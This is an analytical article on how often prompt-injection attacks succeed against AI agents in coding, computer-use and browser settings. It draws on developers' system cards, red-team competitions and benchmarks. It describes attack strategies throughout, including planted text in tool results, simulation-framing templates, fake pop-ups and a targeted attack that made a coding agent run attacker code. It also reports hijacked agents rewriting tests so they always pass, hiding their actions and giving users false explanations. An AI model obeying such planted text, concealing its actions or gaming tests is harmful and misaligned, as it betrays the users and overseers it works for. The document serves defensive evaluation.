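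In those 11 scenarios, the average success rate was about 23%, but the published figures don't show how evenly the successes were spread. Attacks might have succeeded about 45 times in 200 attempts in each scenario, or every time in two scenarios and about 11 times in each of the other nine. If two scenarios accounted for most of the successes, a developer could look for whatever made them unusual, while an even spread would suggest a more general weakness.

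The three surviving scenarios aren't necessarily safe. An adaptive attacker can get stuck on an approach that doesn't work, and then its later attempts add little. Another attacker might start with a different approach and succeed quickly.

The original attacker's successes were even more concentrated. Its 0.29% success rate against Opus 4.6 with standard thinking corresponds to eight successes in 2,800 attempts, all in the same scenario. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, we would expect eight successes to fall across about six scenarios. The 0.29% rate therefore reflects a weakness in one scenario more than a small risk in all of them.

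### Safeguards helped less in computer use

With either computer-use attacker, Anthropic's safeguards reduced successful attacks against Sonnet 4.5 much more in coding than in computer use. In coding, they reduced the share of successful attempts by 91% with extended thinking and 95% with standard thinking. In computer use, the reductions were 40% and 33% under the stronger attacker, and 36% and 33% under the original attacker, whose results are in the Opus 4.5 card.

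Safeguards also reduced the number of scenarios broken against Sonnet 4.5 more in coding than in computer use. In coding, the number fell from 28 to 10 with extended thinking and from 35 to 10 with standard thinking. In computer use, the stronger attacker's count fell from 13 to 12 with extended thinking and from 13 to 10 with standard thinking. Anthropic reported that the original attacker's count rose from 12 to 13 in both modes, which could easily be chance.

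This is what we would expect if instructions are harder for software to detect in a screenshot than in text. This result is better evidence for an effect of the environment than the headline comparison, because it changed little when the computer-use attacker changed. But the safeguards may have differed between settings. Anthropic describes the coding safeguards as acting on tool responses and the computer-use safeguards as designed for that setting. The coding filters may also have worked better partly because Anthropic set them to be stricter, which can catch more attacks but also flag more harmless text. Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates alongside these results, so the results don't rule this out.

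## The same developer's tests on later models

The February gap between coding and computer use had closed by July 2026 and reversed by September. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported nearly equal attack success rates per attempt in the two settings. In the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic added a stronger coding attacker, which succeeded in more than half of its attempts against three of four models. In computer use, the attack success rate was no higher than 5% for any of the four.

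Shade again made 200 attempts at each of the 40 coding and 14 computer-use scenarios. The browser test used attacks by professional red teamers, people who attack a system so that its owner can fix it, with ten attempts per scenario. These are the attempt-level rates without safeguards against prompt injection, with the number of scenarios broken in brackets:

| Card | Model | Thinking | Coding | Coding, stronger attacker | Computer use | Browser use |
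|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 4.8 | On | 7.03% (23/40) | – | 7.14% (7/14) | 31.5% (81/129) |
| July | Opus 4.8 | Off | 17.44% (38/40) | – | 6.21% (9/14) | 17.8% (60/129) |
| July | Sonnet 5 | On | 0.31% (7/40) | – | 2.25% (4/14) | 0.93% (9/129) |
| July | Mythos 5 | On | 0.45% (8/40) | – | 0.82% (4/14) | 29.7% (71/129) |
| July | Opus 5 | On | 0.56% (13/40) | – | 0.54% (1/14) | 3.70% (11/129) |
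| September | Sonnet 5 | On | 0.3% (7/40) | 19.47% (36/40) | 2.25% (4/14) | 0.28% (2/110) |
| September | Sonnet 5 | Off | 0.15% (4/40) | 40.30% (40/40) | 4.86% (7/14) | – |
| September | Opus 5 | On | 2.68% (27/40) | 90.93% (40/40) | 0.18% (1/14) | 2.09% (7/110) |
| September | Opus 5 | Off | 3.61% (29/40) | 84.94% (40/40) | 3.57% (4/14) | – |
| September | Fable 5 | On | 9.70% (31/40) | 86.87% (40/40) | 2.50% (6/14) | 6.04% (18/110) |
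| September | Fable 5.1 | On | 9.26% (31/40) | 56.87% (38/40) | 0.07% (2/14) | 2.64% (10/110) |

### July: no consistent gap

Opus 4.8 was about equally vulnerable in coding and computer use when it reasoned before acting. With thinking off, attacks succeeded more than twice as often in coding and slightly less often in computer use, so it was much more vulnerable in coding. In that condition, Shade broke 38 of 40 coding scenarios and nine of 14 computer-use scenarios. If the 47 broken scenarios had been distributed at random among all 54, nine or fewer would have been computer-use scenarios only about 1% of the time.

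That result is also biased, because the upgraded coding attacker had trained on Opus 4.6 and other past models, and attacks that work on one model often work on its close successors. Opus 4.8 was therefore likely to be vulnerable to this attacker, just as Opus 4.6 had been at a disadvantage in computer use because it faced an upgraded attacker there.

For Opus 5, whether the risk differs between coding and computer use depends on how success is counted. Its 0.56% in coding is about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, spread over 13 scenarios. Its 0.54% in computer use is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all in one scenario. Individual attempts were therefore about as likely to succeed in either setting, but an attacker who kept trying could break a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer-use scenarios. This difference is suggestive at best. If the 14 scenarios broken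 across both settings had been distributed at random, there would have been about a 6% chance that at most one was in computer use.

Sonnet 5 still fits the February pattern. Attempts against it succeeded about seven times as often in computer use as in coding, though the scenario counts (four of 14 in computer use and seven of 40 in coding) could easily differ that much by chance. Mythos 5 shows a weaker difference in the same direction.

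The rates varied more between models than between settings. With thinking on, the July coding rates ranged from 0.31% for Sonnet 5 to 7.03% for Opus 4.8, a 23-fold difference, while no model's coding and computer-use rates differed by much more than sevenfold. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the rate fell by 92% in both coding and computer use, and by 88% in the browser. The improvement must have come from the models themselves, and it seems to have carried over to every setting. Part of the fall in coding may have occurred because the attacker had practised on earlier models, which would have favoured any newer one.

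### Browser use as a third setting

If screenshots were the main problem, success rates in the browser would fall between those for coding and computer use. In July, only Sonnet 5 fitted that prediction. Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 all did worst in the browser.

Mythos 5 had the most surprising results. Its attack success rates in coding and computer use were both below 1%, close to those of Opus 5, but attackers succeeded in 29.7% of browser attempts, eight times the rate for Opus 5. A buyer could not have predicted the browser result from the other two.

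The browser figures are hard to compare with the others because the attacks came from people rather than Shade. An attempt in the browser test may be a polished attack that has already worked, while many of Shade's 200 attempts are presumably experiments. For the browser test, Anthropic used environments it had kept out of training, delivered the attacks through screenshots or page text, and ran the models in the software behind Claude Cowork.

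The pattern of successes supports this reading, because a few browser attacks worked reliably while many coding attacks worked only occasionally. Against Opus 5, the browser attacks succeeded about 48 times in the 11 scenarios they broke, or in more than 40% of the attempts at those scenarios. In the 13 coding scenarios that Shade broke, fewer than 2% of attempts succeeded.

Attackers broke 63% of browser scenarios against Opus 4.8 within ten attempts, compared with 50% of computer-use scenarios within 200. The browser figure would have been higher if attackers had been given more attempts.

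Browser results also changed between the two cards for reasons that have little to do with the models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share the same underlying model, yet the browser rate was 29.7% for Mythos 5 in July and 6.04% for Fable 5 in September. Successful attacks on Sonnet 5 also fell, from about 12 to three. Between the two cards, Anthropic reduced the test from 129 environments to 110. It described the July test as adaptive, and explained in September that testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7 before applying them to newer models. The September version was probably easier, so neither drop is good evidence of progress.

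### When another model answers

In the September card, the coding rate for Opus 5 with thinking on was 2.68%, almost five times its July rate. A different model had answered more than half of the requests reported under Opus 5's name.

Anthropic's most capable models have classifiers that check for misuse in cybersecurity and biology. When the cybersecurity classifier flags a request, the product passes it to Opus 4.8, an older model with weaker hacking skills. This is meant to stop malicious users from getting expert help with an attack. But prompt injections in coding often contain instructions that resemble hacking, such as sending out private data, so they can trigger the classifier even when the user is innocent, and the request then goes to a model that is more vulnerable to prompt injection.

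Anthropic included this fallback in its September tests for the first time, to match what users of its products get. In the coding test with the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 served 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5, 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1 and 99% of those sent to Fable 5. Sonnet 5 had no fallback.

This is more than enough to explain the change for Opus 5. If 57% of requests had gone to Opus 4.8 at its July attack success rate of 7.03%, and the rest to Opus 5 at 0.56%, the combined rate would have been about 4.2%, higher than the 2.68% that Anthropic measured. Sonnet 5's rate stayed at 0.3%, but this may not be new evidence. Several of its September figures match the July ones to the last digit, so Anthropic may have reprinted the earlier results.

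For Fable 5.1, Anthropic published enough detail to separate the attacks that the fallback models received from those that Fable 5.1 handled itself:

| Test | Share that fell back | Successes through the fallback | Successes against Fable 5.1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 95% | 9.77% of requests | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | About 64% | About 89% of requests | 0 of 2,826 |
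| Computer use | 10% | 1 | 1 of about 2,500 |
| Browser use | 16% | 21 | 8 of about 920 |

(The 89%, and the totals for computer use and the browser, follow from the published percentages.)

The product called Fable 5.1 did worst in coding, although the model itself did best there. In the browser tests, nearly all the attacks that succeeded through the fallback were also against Opus 4.8, where about one in six of the browser attacks it received succeeded. The biology classifier flagged some browser requests, which went to Opus 5 instead. Anthropic checked the successful browser attacks by hand and found that all were in low-severity scenarios.

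However, the result of 0 of 2,826 probably overstates how well Fable 5.1 resists attacks on code. The classifier removed the requests that looked most like hacking, so Fable 5.1 never answered them. The remaining attacks may have been less direct, or aimed at goals that were harder for Shade to achieve. Gray Swan would have to run the same attacks with the classifier off to learn how Fable 5.1 would have handled the removed requests, but Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep it on.

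The fallback didn't always help the attacker. Gray Swan also maintains a benchmark of fixed attacks collected from people in its public competitions. About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs in that benchmark fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with under 10% in computer use and tool use. Yet attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs that fell back and four of 5,471 that didn't, nearly the same rate. The fallback probably helped Shade's coding attacker because that attacker had trained on earlier Claude models, which were much like Opus 4.8, whereas the benchmark's attacks came from competitions that targeted models from several developers.

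The attacks that Opus 4.8 fell for as the fallback matter to someone deciding whether to let Fable 5.1 work on a repository, because a real attacker would benefit from the same switch. But the combined rates are nearly useless for learning whether code or screens make a model easier to fool, since Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests in one setting and 10% in the other. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

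### The corrected thinking settings

Gray Swan also found an error in its earlier tests. Claude 5 models had used adaptive thinking, where the model decides how much to reason, in runs labelled "without thinking", because a change in the default settings of Anthropic's API had turned it on. The July card therefore has two sets of results for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, both with some form of thinking. Opus 4.8 belongs to an earlier generation, so comparing its two July results in coding and computer use should still show the effect of thinking.

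The error seems to explain why the computer-use rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.39% in the July "without thinking" runs to 3.57% in the corrected runs, with successes in four scenarios instead of one. The fallback is unlikely to have caused this increase, because it also applied to the September runs with thinking, and their rate fell from 0.54% to 0.18%. The error can't explain why the coding rate for Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, because both of those runs had thinking on.

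In the corrected results, the effect of turning off thinking varied with the setting and the attacker. In computer use, turning thinking off made both Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 easier to attack. In coding, it left Sonnet 5 about as safe as before against the earlier attacker but roughly doubled its risk against the stronger one.

The mislabelled runs also give a rough idea of the noise. In July, Shade broke 13 coding scenarios in one run against Opus 5 and eight in the other, both with thinking, so a difference of a few scenarios between two models means little.

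Anthropic's July browser results included figures for models running in Cowork with thinking turned off, but Anthropic wrote in September that thinking can't be turned off there, so it's unclear what the 17.8% for Opus 4.8 measured.

### A stronger attacker reverses the gap

For the September card, Gray Swan trained another coding attacker for longer and on a more diverse set of attacks. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 with thinking on and broke all 40 scenarios. In computer use, attacks on the same model succeeded in 0.18% of attempts and broke one of 14 scenarios.

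This is nearly the reverse of the February result for Opus 4.6. Both times, the setting where the developer had just introduced a new attacker looked far more dangerous.

The fallback can't explain the rise in the attack success rate from 9.26% to 56.87% between the two coding tests, because the share of Fable 5.1's requests that went to Opus 4.8 fell from 95% to about 64%. Opus 4.8 was much easier to fool in the second test because the attacker was better. Anthropic also reports that some successful attacks on Opus 5 and Fable 5 were against those models directly.

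Sonnet 5 offers the clearest comparison because none of its responses came from another model. With thinking on and no safeguards, its attack success rate in coding was 0.3% against the earlier attacker and 19.47% against the stronger one, on the same 40 scenarios. Its rate in computer use was 2.25%. Whether Sonnet 5 is safer in coding or in computer use therefore depends only on which coding attacker Gray Swan used. With thinking off, the coding rates were further apart, at 0.15% and 40.30%, and the computer-use rate was again between them, at 4.86%.

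These results don't show that coding is now the more dangerous setting. Anthropic regards the new attacker's results as a stress test, with a threat model far more permissive than it expects in the real world. An equally determined effort in computer use might raise the rates there just as much. Readers can't tell from these cards, because neither gives the amount of training or computing each attacker received.

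The stronger attacker showed that the low attack success rates in coding in February and July were at least partly due to the limits of the attackers used then. Nearly every one of these coding scenarios had a weakness that some attack could exploit in current models.

### What probes and auto mode removed

Anthropic measured two kinds of safeguard. Probes flag injected text in tool results before the model acts on it, and auto mode adds the classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The coding and computer-use tests measured probes alone, while the browser test measured auto mode. These are the shares of successful attempts that the safeguards removed with thinking on, calculated from the published rates:

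| Card | Model | Coding, probes | Coding, stronger attacker, probes | Computer use, probes | Browser use, auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | Opus 4.8 | 70% | – | 28% | 99.7% |
| July | Mythos 5 | 9% | – | 44% | 100% |
| July | Opus 5 | 68% | – | 54% | 100% |
| September | Opus 5 | 85% | 80% | 0% | 100% |
| September | Sonnet 5 | 70% | 19% | 35% | 100% |
| September | Fable 5 | 75% | 61% | 23% | 98.5% |
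| September | Fable 5.1 | 78% | 77% | 0% | 100% |

Probes usually removed a larger share of successful attacks in coding than in computer use, as safeguards had in February. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because some of the computer-use percentages are based on only a few successful attacks. On Fable 5.1, for example, two attacks succeeded with probes and two without. The pattern also has exceptions, since probes did little for Mythos 5 in coding but removed 79% of the successful attacks on Sonnet 5 in computer use with thinking off.

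Probes cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate by 80% against Opus 5 but by only 19% against Sonnet 5, or 7% with Sonnet 5's thinking off. Sonnet 5 was by far the safest of the four models without probes, but Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rate with them, at 12.80%. The benefit of probes therefore depends on the model as well as the setting, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

In that test, probes alone did little to stop a persistent attacker. They reduced the attack success rate against Opus 5 from 90.93% to 18.21%, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios, because someone who can try 200 times can succeed even when most attempts fail.

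Auto mode did far better in the browser. In July, it cut the success rate of attacks against Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, and no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5. In September, one attack against Fable 5 succeeded, after the session had fallen back to Opus 4.8. One of the two layers works on what the agent reads and the other on what it does, so an attack has to get past both.

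The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is based on the July result, in which attackers succeeded in none of 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with auto mode running. Without safeguards, they succeeded in 11 of the same 129. The coding and computer-use results don't include auto mode, so the comparison doesn't show that the browser is the safest setting.

An outside test showed that a system can resist every injection in one evaluation and still be vulnerable to others. Auto mode became the default in Claude Code in August 2026. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Opus 5 in that mode. wunderwuzzi, a security researcher, then built a targeted attack in which a request to summarize a website led Claude Code to run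 the attacker's code. It worked in 60% to 80% of a small number of trials.

Both results can be true, because the 72 scenarios tested auto mode against a range of attacks its designers hadn't seen, while the researcher looked for one attack that would get past it. Even if the 72 had been a random sample of possible scenarios, zero successful attacks would be compatible with up to 5% of scenarios being vulnerable. The successful attack also involved both settings, because a coding agent read it on a web page.

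### What developers disclose

Anthropic reported in September that Claude Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on all of its prompt injection tests but had one weakness elsewhere. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes the newer model as more resistant to attacks in web pages and tools but less resistant to attacks in text that users paste in themselves. Pasted text arrives in the user's own message, so it lacks the label that marks a file or web page as outside material. A developer who pastes an error log into a coding agent and an office worker who pastes an email into a browser agent would both run this risk, and tests organised by setting could easily miss it.

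Future results will also need a breakdown by the model that answered. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) announced the first Sonnet model with cybersecurity fallbacks, so newer Sonnet models may no longer provide the clean comparison that Sonnet 5 did. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), also from Anthropic, similarly describes Fable 5.2, which followed in November, as a version of Mythos 5.2 with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

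OpenAI's headline figures are less detailed. The company reported that GPT-6 Sol was 97.13% robust against indirect prompt injection and 99.99% robust against direct attacks (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). A single figure for indirect injection doesn't show whether the risk differs between coding and computer use. The overall success rate would be 2.87% if attacks succeeded equally often in both settings, but also if half the attacks were in each setting and they never succeeded in coding but succeeded 5.74% of the time in computer use.

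Gray Swan's benchmark partly fills the gap because it tests models from several developers against the same attacks in coding, tool use and computer use, but the test conditions differ. Anthropic notes that Gray Swan tested Claude models without safeguards specific to prompt injection, and understands that it tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include such safeguards. One model, Qwen 3.8, has no computer-use result.

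## Public competitions in which people attack several kinds of agent

Most of the evidence so far comes from one developer, which tested its own models with attackers that differed between settings. Public competitions haven't produced a consistent ranking either, although they should allow a fairer comparison because the same people can attack several developers' models in coding, tool use and computer use under one set of rules. In the largest competition to cover all three settings, attacks succeeded slightly less often in coding than in computer use. In a smaller, later one, attacks on three Claude models succeeded more often in coding than in computer use. In a benchmark built from competition attacks, two recent Claude models were by far the most vulnerable in graphical computer use.

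### How the Arena worked

In a challenge in March and April 2025, Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes against 22 models, but the scenarios covered only tool use. Gray Swan's later Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, added coding and computer use. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of the 41 scenarios, 18 covered tool use, 15 covered coding and eight covered computer use. The published results leave out four scenarios that served as a pilot.

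Each scenario began partway through a conversation that the organisers had prepared. The conversation contained the user's request, the agent's first steps and some outside content the agent had retrieved. The organisers left one slot in that content for the attacker's text, such as the comment field of a product review or a passage in a project's documentation. The model then had a single turn to respond, though it could make several rounds of tool calls within that turn. Participants could start again with different text, but they couldn't send the agent a follow-up message.

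The planted text was already in the conversation when the model took over, so every agent was certain to receive it, unlike in Anthropic's February coding test.

The harmful actions resembled the work the agent was already doing. In one coding scenario, a user asked for help with an open-source database package, and the attacker tried to get the agent to rewrite a test so it would always pass. In a computer-use scenario, a user asked for a single pack of coffee, and the attacker tried to get the agent to choose the three-pack.

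Two automated judges decided whether an attack had succeeded. One was a program that checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action (a particular function call, command, file change or click). The other was a language model that scored the agent's visible response from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, each with a pass mark of 7. One criterion was always concealment, and some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. Attacks had to pass both judges in 32 scenarios, while seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model. Gray Swan presents the concealment rule as the competition's main novelty, since earlier research had largely ignored whether the user would notice an attack.

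The rule makes the success rates lower than the rates at which agents obeyed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those also passed the second judge, which gives its overall success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, 23.7% of the harmful actions passed. Dziemian and colleagues don't break these figures down by setting, so comparing settings could be misleading. If coding agents tend to list every command they ran, some attacks would fail the concealment test after doing the damage, and coding would look safer than it was.

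### Results by setting

These are the attempt-level success rates for all models together:

| Setting | Attack success rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 4.68% to 4.96% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 2.96% to 3.31% |
| Coding | 2.51% | 2.41% to 2.62% |

Attacks succeeded about 1.25 times as often in computer use as in coding, a much smaller difference than the February contrast between 0% and 78.6%. The rates for coding and tool use differed more, with one almost double the other. Screenshots can't explain that difference, because agents in both settings read text.

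Two models were exceptions to the overall pattern, with attacks succeeding more often in computer use than in tool use. The rates were 16.2% and 8.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 1.1% and 0.6% for Opus 4.5. The paper states that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Opus 4.5, but its figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro contradict this.

Gemini's computer-use rate was about 15 times that of Opus 4.5 on the same eight scenarios, while the averages for the best and worst settings differ by less than a factor of two. A buyer choosing between these two models for computer use would learn much more from their individual results than from the computer-use average. General ability doesn't seem to explain such differences. Across the 13 models, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between success rates and scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level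 science questions.

### Problems with comparing the averages

The three averages don't cover the same models. DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and SecAlign 70B can't process images, so participants attacked them only in coding and tool use. These three models have openly available weights, and Dziemian and colleagues found that such models were generally easier to attack. Leaving them out of the computer-use average probably made computer use look safer relative to the other settings.

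Gemini has the opposite effect. If participants had divided their computer-use attempts equally among the ten models with vision, Gemini would account for about half of all computer-use successes, and attacks on the other nine models would have succeeded about 1.7% of the time on average. The attack success rate against Gemini in coding must have been below its overall 8.5%, because its rates in the other two settings were both higher. With coding attempts divided equally among all 13 models, the coding average without Gemini would therefore be at least 2.0%. So excluding Gemini alone could make coding look riskier than computer use.

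The participants didn't divide their effort equally. They chose which scenarios and models to attack, although the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order. Most models attracted 130 to 160 participants, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it. These findings support comparisons between models but not between settings, because a setting that attracts beginners, or people trying out half-formed ideas, will have a lower success rate than one that attracts experts with a finished attack.

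The confidence intervals are also far too narrow for judging how coding and computer use differ in general. An interval as tight as the one for coding requires about 85,000 independent attempts, but the attempts in the competition were not independent. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The organisers removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one word changed still counted as new. All the computer-use attempts targeted the same eight scenarios.

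A standard formula gives a sense of how much this matters. If each scenario receives *m* attempts and the outcomes within a scenario have a correlation of *ρ*, the interval should be wider by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). Take 5,000 attempts per scenario and a correlation of just 0.01, which is what we would see if the scenarios' true success rates typically differed from a 3% average by about 1.7 percentage points. The intervals become about seven times as wide:

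| Setting | Published interval | Interval with a correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.68% to 4.96% | 3.8% to 5.8% |
| Computer use | 2.96% to 3.31% | 1.9% to 4.4% |
| Coding | 2.41% to 2.62% | 1.8% to 3.3% |

The correlation is hypothetical, but real scenarios could easily vary by more than it implies. Even at a correlation of 0.01, the intervals for coding and computer use overlap almost completely, though the difference between coding and tool use remains.

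All the models except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 ran without thinking. In Anthropic's later tests, turning thinking off could change a model's vulnerability by different amounts in different settings, so the Arena might have ranked the settings differently with thinking on. Dziemian and colleagues compared the two modes directly only for Kimi K2, by rerunning a fixed set of successful attacks. About 30% worked with thinking and 35% without. Kimi K2 has no vision, so this comparison can't show whether thinking protects coding agents or computer-use agents more.

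### Did the coding scenarios resemble safety training?

Dziemian and colleagues tentatively attribute the low rate in coding to more realistic scenarios, which they built from transcripts of real coding-agent sessions and copies of real open-source repositories. In the other scenarios, a language model made up some of the tool results, and the computer-use tasks ran on simple web pages built for the competition. The coding scenarios may therefore have looked more like the examples developers use in safety training, and models may have resisted attacks better when the material was familiar.

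If this is right, the advantage applies to familiar coding work and might not extend to work such as maintaining a company's private build system with unusual conventions. It would also mean that tool use and computer use are less risky in real products than in the Arena, because real products would give the model more realistic input.

The competition didn't test this idea, and the results fit other explanations equally well. The harmful actions differed between settings, and running an unfamiliar script may be easier for a model to recognise as suspicious than marking an email as read. Coding agents may also have revealed more of what they had done. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting the same planted text and harmful action into a real transcript and a simulated one. Dziemian and colleagues plan to collect real transcripts for tool use and computer use in future rounds.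 If success rates in those two settings fall towards the coding rate while the harmful actions stay similar, their explanation will be more convincing.

### Different attacks worked in different settings

The most successful kinds of attack also depended on the setting. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to label the attempts and reduced the labels to 27 strategies, such as imitating a system message, claiming an emergency or inserting fake reasoning. Only one strategy, hiding a harmful command in a chain of harmless ones, had one of the three highest success rates in more than one setting.

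This is to be expected when an attacker wants a shell command in one setting and a click in another. Copying an attack unchanged from a code file to a web page would therefore be a poor way to compare the two. The Arena allowed a better comparison than a fixed list of attacks would have, because participants could adapt their text to each scenario.

The strategy rankings are less reliable. Attempts averaged about four strategy labels each, so it's hard to credit a success to any one strategy. A skilled participant could also raise the apparent success rate of a favourite technique. Across all settings, 24 of the 27 strategies had success rates between 3.0% and 4.3%, so their rankings depend on small differences.

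Some attacks worked across settings. One template, which presented the whole situation as a simulation, succeeded with small changes in 21 scenarios and against nine models. No setting had more than 18 scenarios, so the template must have worked in at least two settings. One participant submitted all 63 successful attacks with this template, so a single person's discovery could affect the totals considerably.

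### The live bug bounty

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports a smaller competition in which coding agents did worse than computer-use agents. Expert red teamers had one week to attack a set of models in 11 new scenarios: four in coding, four in tool use and three in computer use. Gray Swan, which hosted the event, again hid the models' identities. Each person could submit at most one successful attack per scenario against each model, so nobody could inflate a result with many versions of the same attack.

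Anthropic tested its own models with high thinking effort and without safeguards, and gives these attempt-level success rates:

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Computer use | All settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.1% | 0.35% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.41% | 0% | 0.07% | 0.19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.83% | 0.45% | 1.41% |

Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded about seven times as often in coding as in computer use. For Sonnet 5, the two rates were nearly equal, because the coding rate had fallen by 97% and the computer-use rate by 84%. Both models faced the same scenarios, so the change must have come from the models or from how participants attacked them. Anthropic doesn't explain the change, but one possible cause is more thorough training on coding attacks.

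Three computer-use scenarios are too few to support a general ranking, and the lowest rates probably reflect very few successes. A rate of 0.07%, for example, could be one success in about 1,400 attempts. Coding and tool use also rank in a different order for Sonnet 5 than for Opus 4.8, which a few successes could easily cause.

Attacks succeeded more often overall against other developers' models than against the Claude models, at 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those models ran as customers get them, which may include safeguards, so the comparison if anything favours them. The highest rate for any model in the bounty was 14.29%.

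### The benchmark built from competition attacks

The version of Gray Swan's benchmark that Anthropic reported in July 2026 had 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, all newer than the Arena's. By September it had grown to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Gray Swan chose attacks that worked against several models. The main measure is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 and a model report by Anthropic (2026) give these results:

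| Published | Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| July | Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| July | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| July | Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| July | GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| September | Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
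| September | Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| September | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.0% |
| October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7.1% |
| October | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% |

In September, most models from other developers had rates between 24% and 53%. Figures from different months aren't directly comparable. The rate for Opus 5 more than doubled between July and September, after Gray Swan added scenarios and attacks and Anthropic began including the fallback to older models.

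For two of these models, Anthropic also gives the results by setting:

| Model | Coding | Tool use | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.3% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.2% | 4.0% | 24.4% |

The apparent difference between settings in Fable 5.1's figures rests on very few successful attacks. Only five of 7,124 runs across the three settings succeeded, so the 4.1% in computer use represents at most five successes. Gray Swan seems to have run each attack about four times, so one effective attack could have produced most of the successes. Against Shade's stronger coding attacker, the same product did far worse in coding than in computer use, because an older model answered many of the requests.

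The Haiku 5.5 result is firmer evidence, since a rate of 24.4% is hard to attribute to one or two lucky attacks. It also weakens the argument that computer use looks dangerous because the test pages are unrealistic. Anthropic describes the newer scenarios as being as realistic as the tasks models can do today, yet the difference between computer use and coding was much larger for Haiku 5.5 than in the Arena.

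Even so, a fixed collection of attacks can make one setting look safer than another. In the Arena, attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time against every other model, while none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. If the benchmark's coding attacks came mainly from successes against weak models and its computer-use attacks from successes against strong ones, a new model would look safer in coding for that reason alone. Training could have a similar effect. After the Arena, Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks that had targeted its models, and a developer that trained on them would probably improve most in the settings where it had the most examples.

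The gap disappeared when Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 with a different attacker, a version of Shade that had trained on earlier Claude models. Fewer than one in 1,000 attempts succeeded in either coding or computer use, whereas a 24.4% chance of success within 15 attempts would mean about 1.8% per attempt if every attempt were equally likely to work. Shade's attacks may have depended on weaknesses that earlier Claude models had and Haiku 5.5 didn't, while Gray Swan had picked the benchmark's attacks because they worked on many models. Against the older Haiku 4.5, Shade succeeded in 58% of attempts in coding and 19% in computer use.

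## Experiments on agents that read screens and web pages

In the closest tests of whether computer-use agents are easier to hijack because they see planted text as an image, models were usually less likely to follow an instruction in an image than the same instruction in text. Experiments with browser and desktop agents suggest that other factors matter, such as how well the planted goal fits the user's task and whether the agent has the skill to carry it out. None of these experiments included a coding agent, so they can test explanations for a difference in risk between coding agents and computer-use agents but can't measure that difference.

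### Pop-ups on old and new models

In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2025) put fake pop-ups on the screens of agents doing easy desktop and web tasks. Agents built on five models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic clicked the pop-up in an average of 86% of the steps where one was present. Clicking had no effect in the experiment, so a stuck agent could click the same pop-up repeatedly, and each click counted toward that figure.

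The pop-ups also restated the user's request, which a real attacker would rarely know. When the attacker had to guess the request from what was on the screen, the click rate fell by 61%.

Pop-ups still work on some newer models. For *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), Ding, Zhai and colleagues wrote pop-ups to suit what the agent was doing in each of 50 tasks. On the same screens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose to trust the pop-up in 94% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5, a model of the same generation, did so in 44%. A task counted if this happened in any of three runs. These figures don't show whether models have improved since the earlier study, because the pop-ups and the counting both differ.

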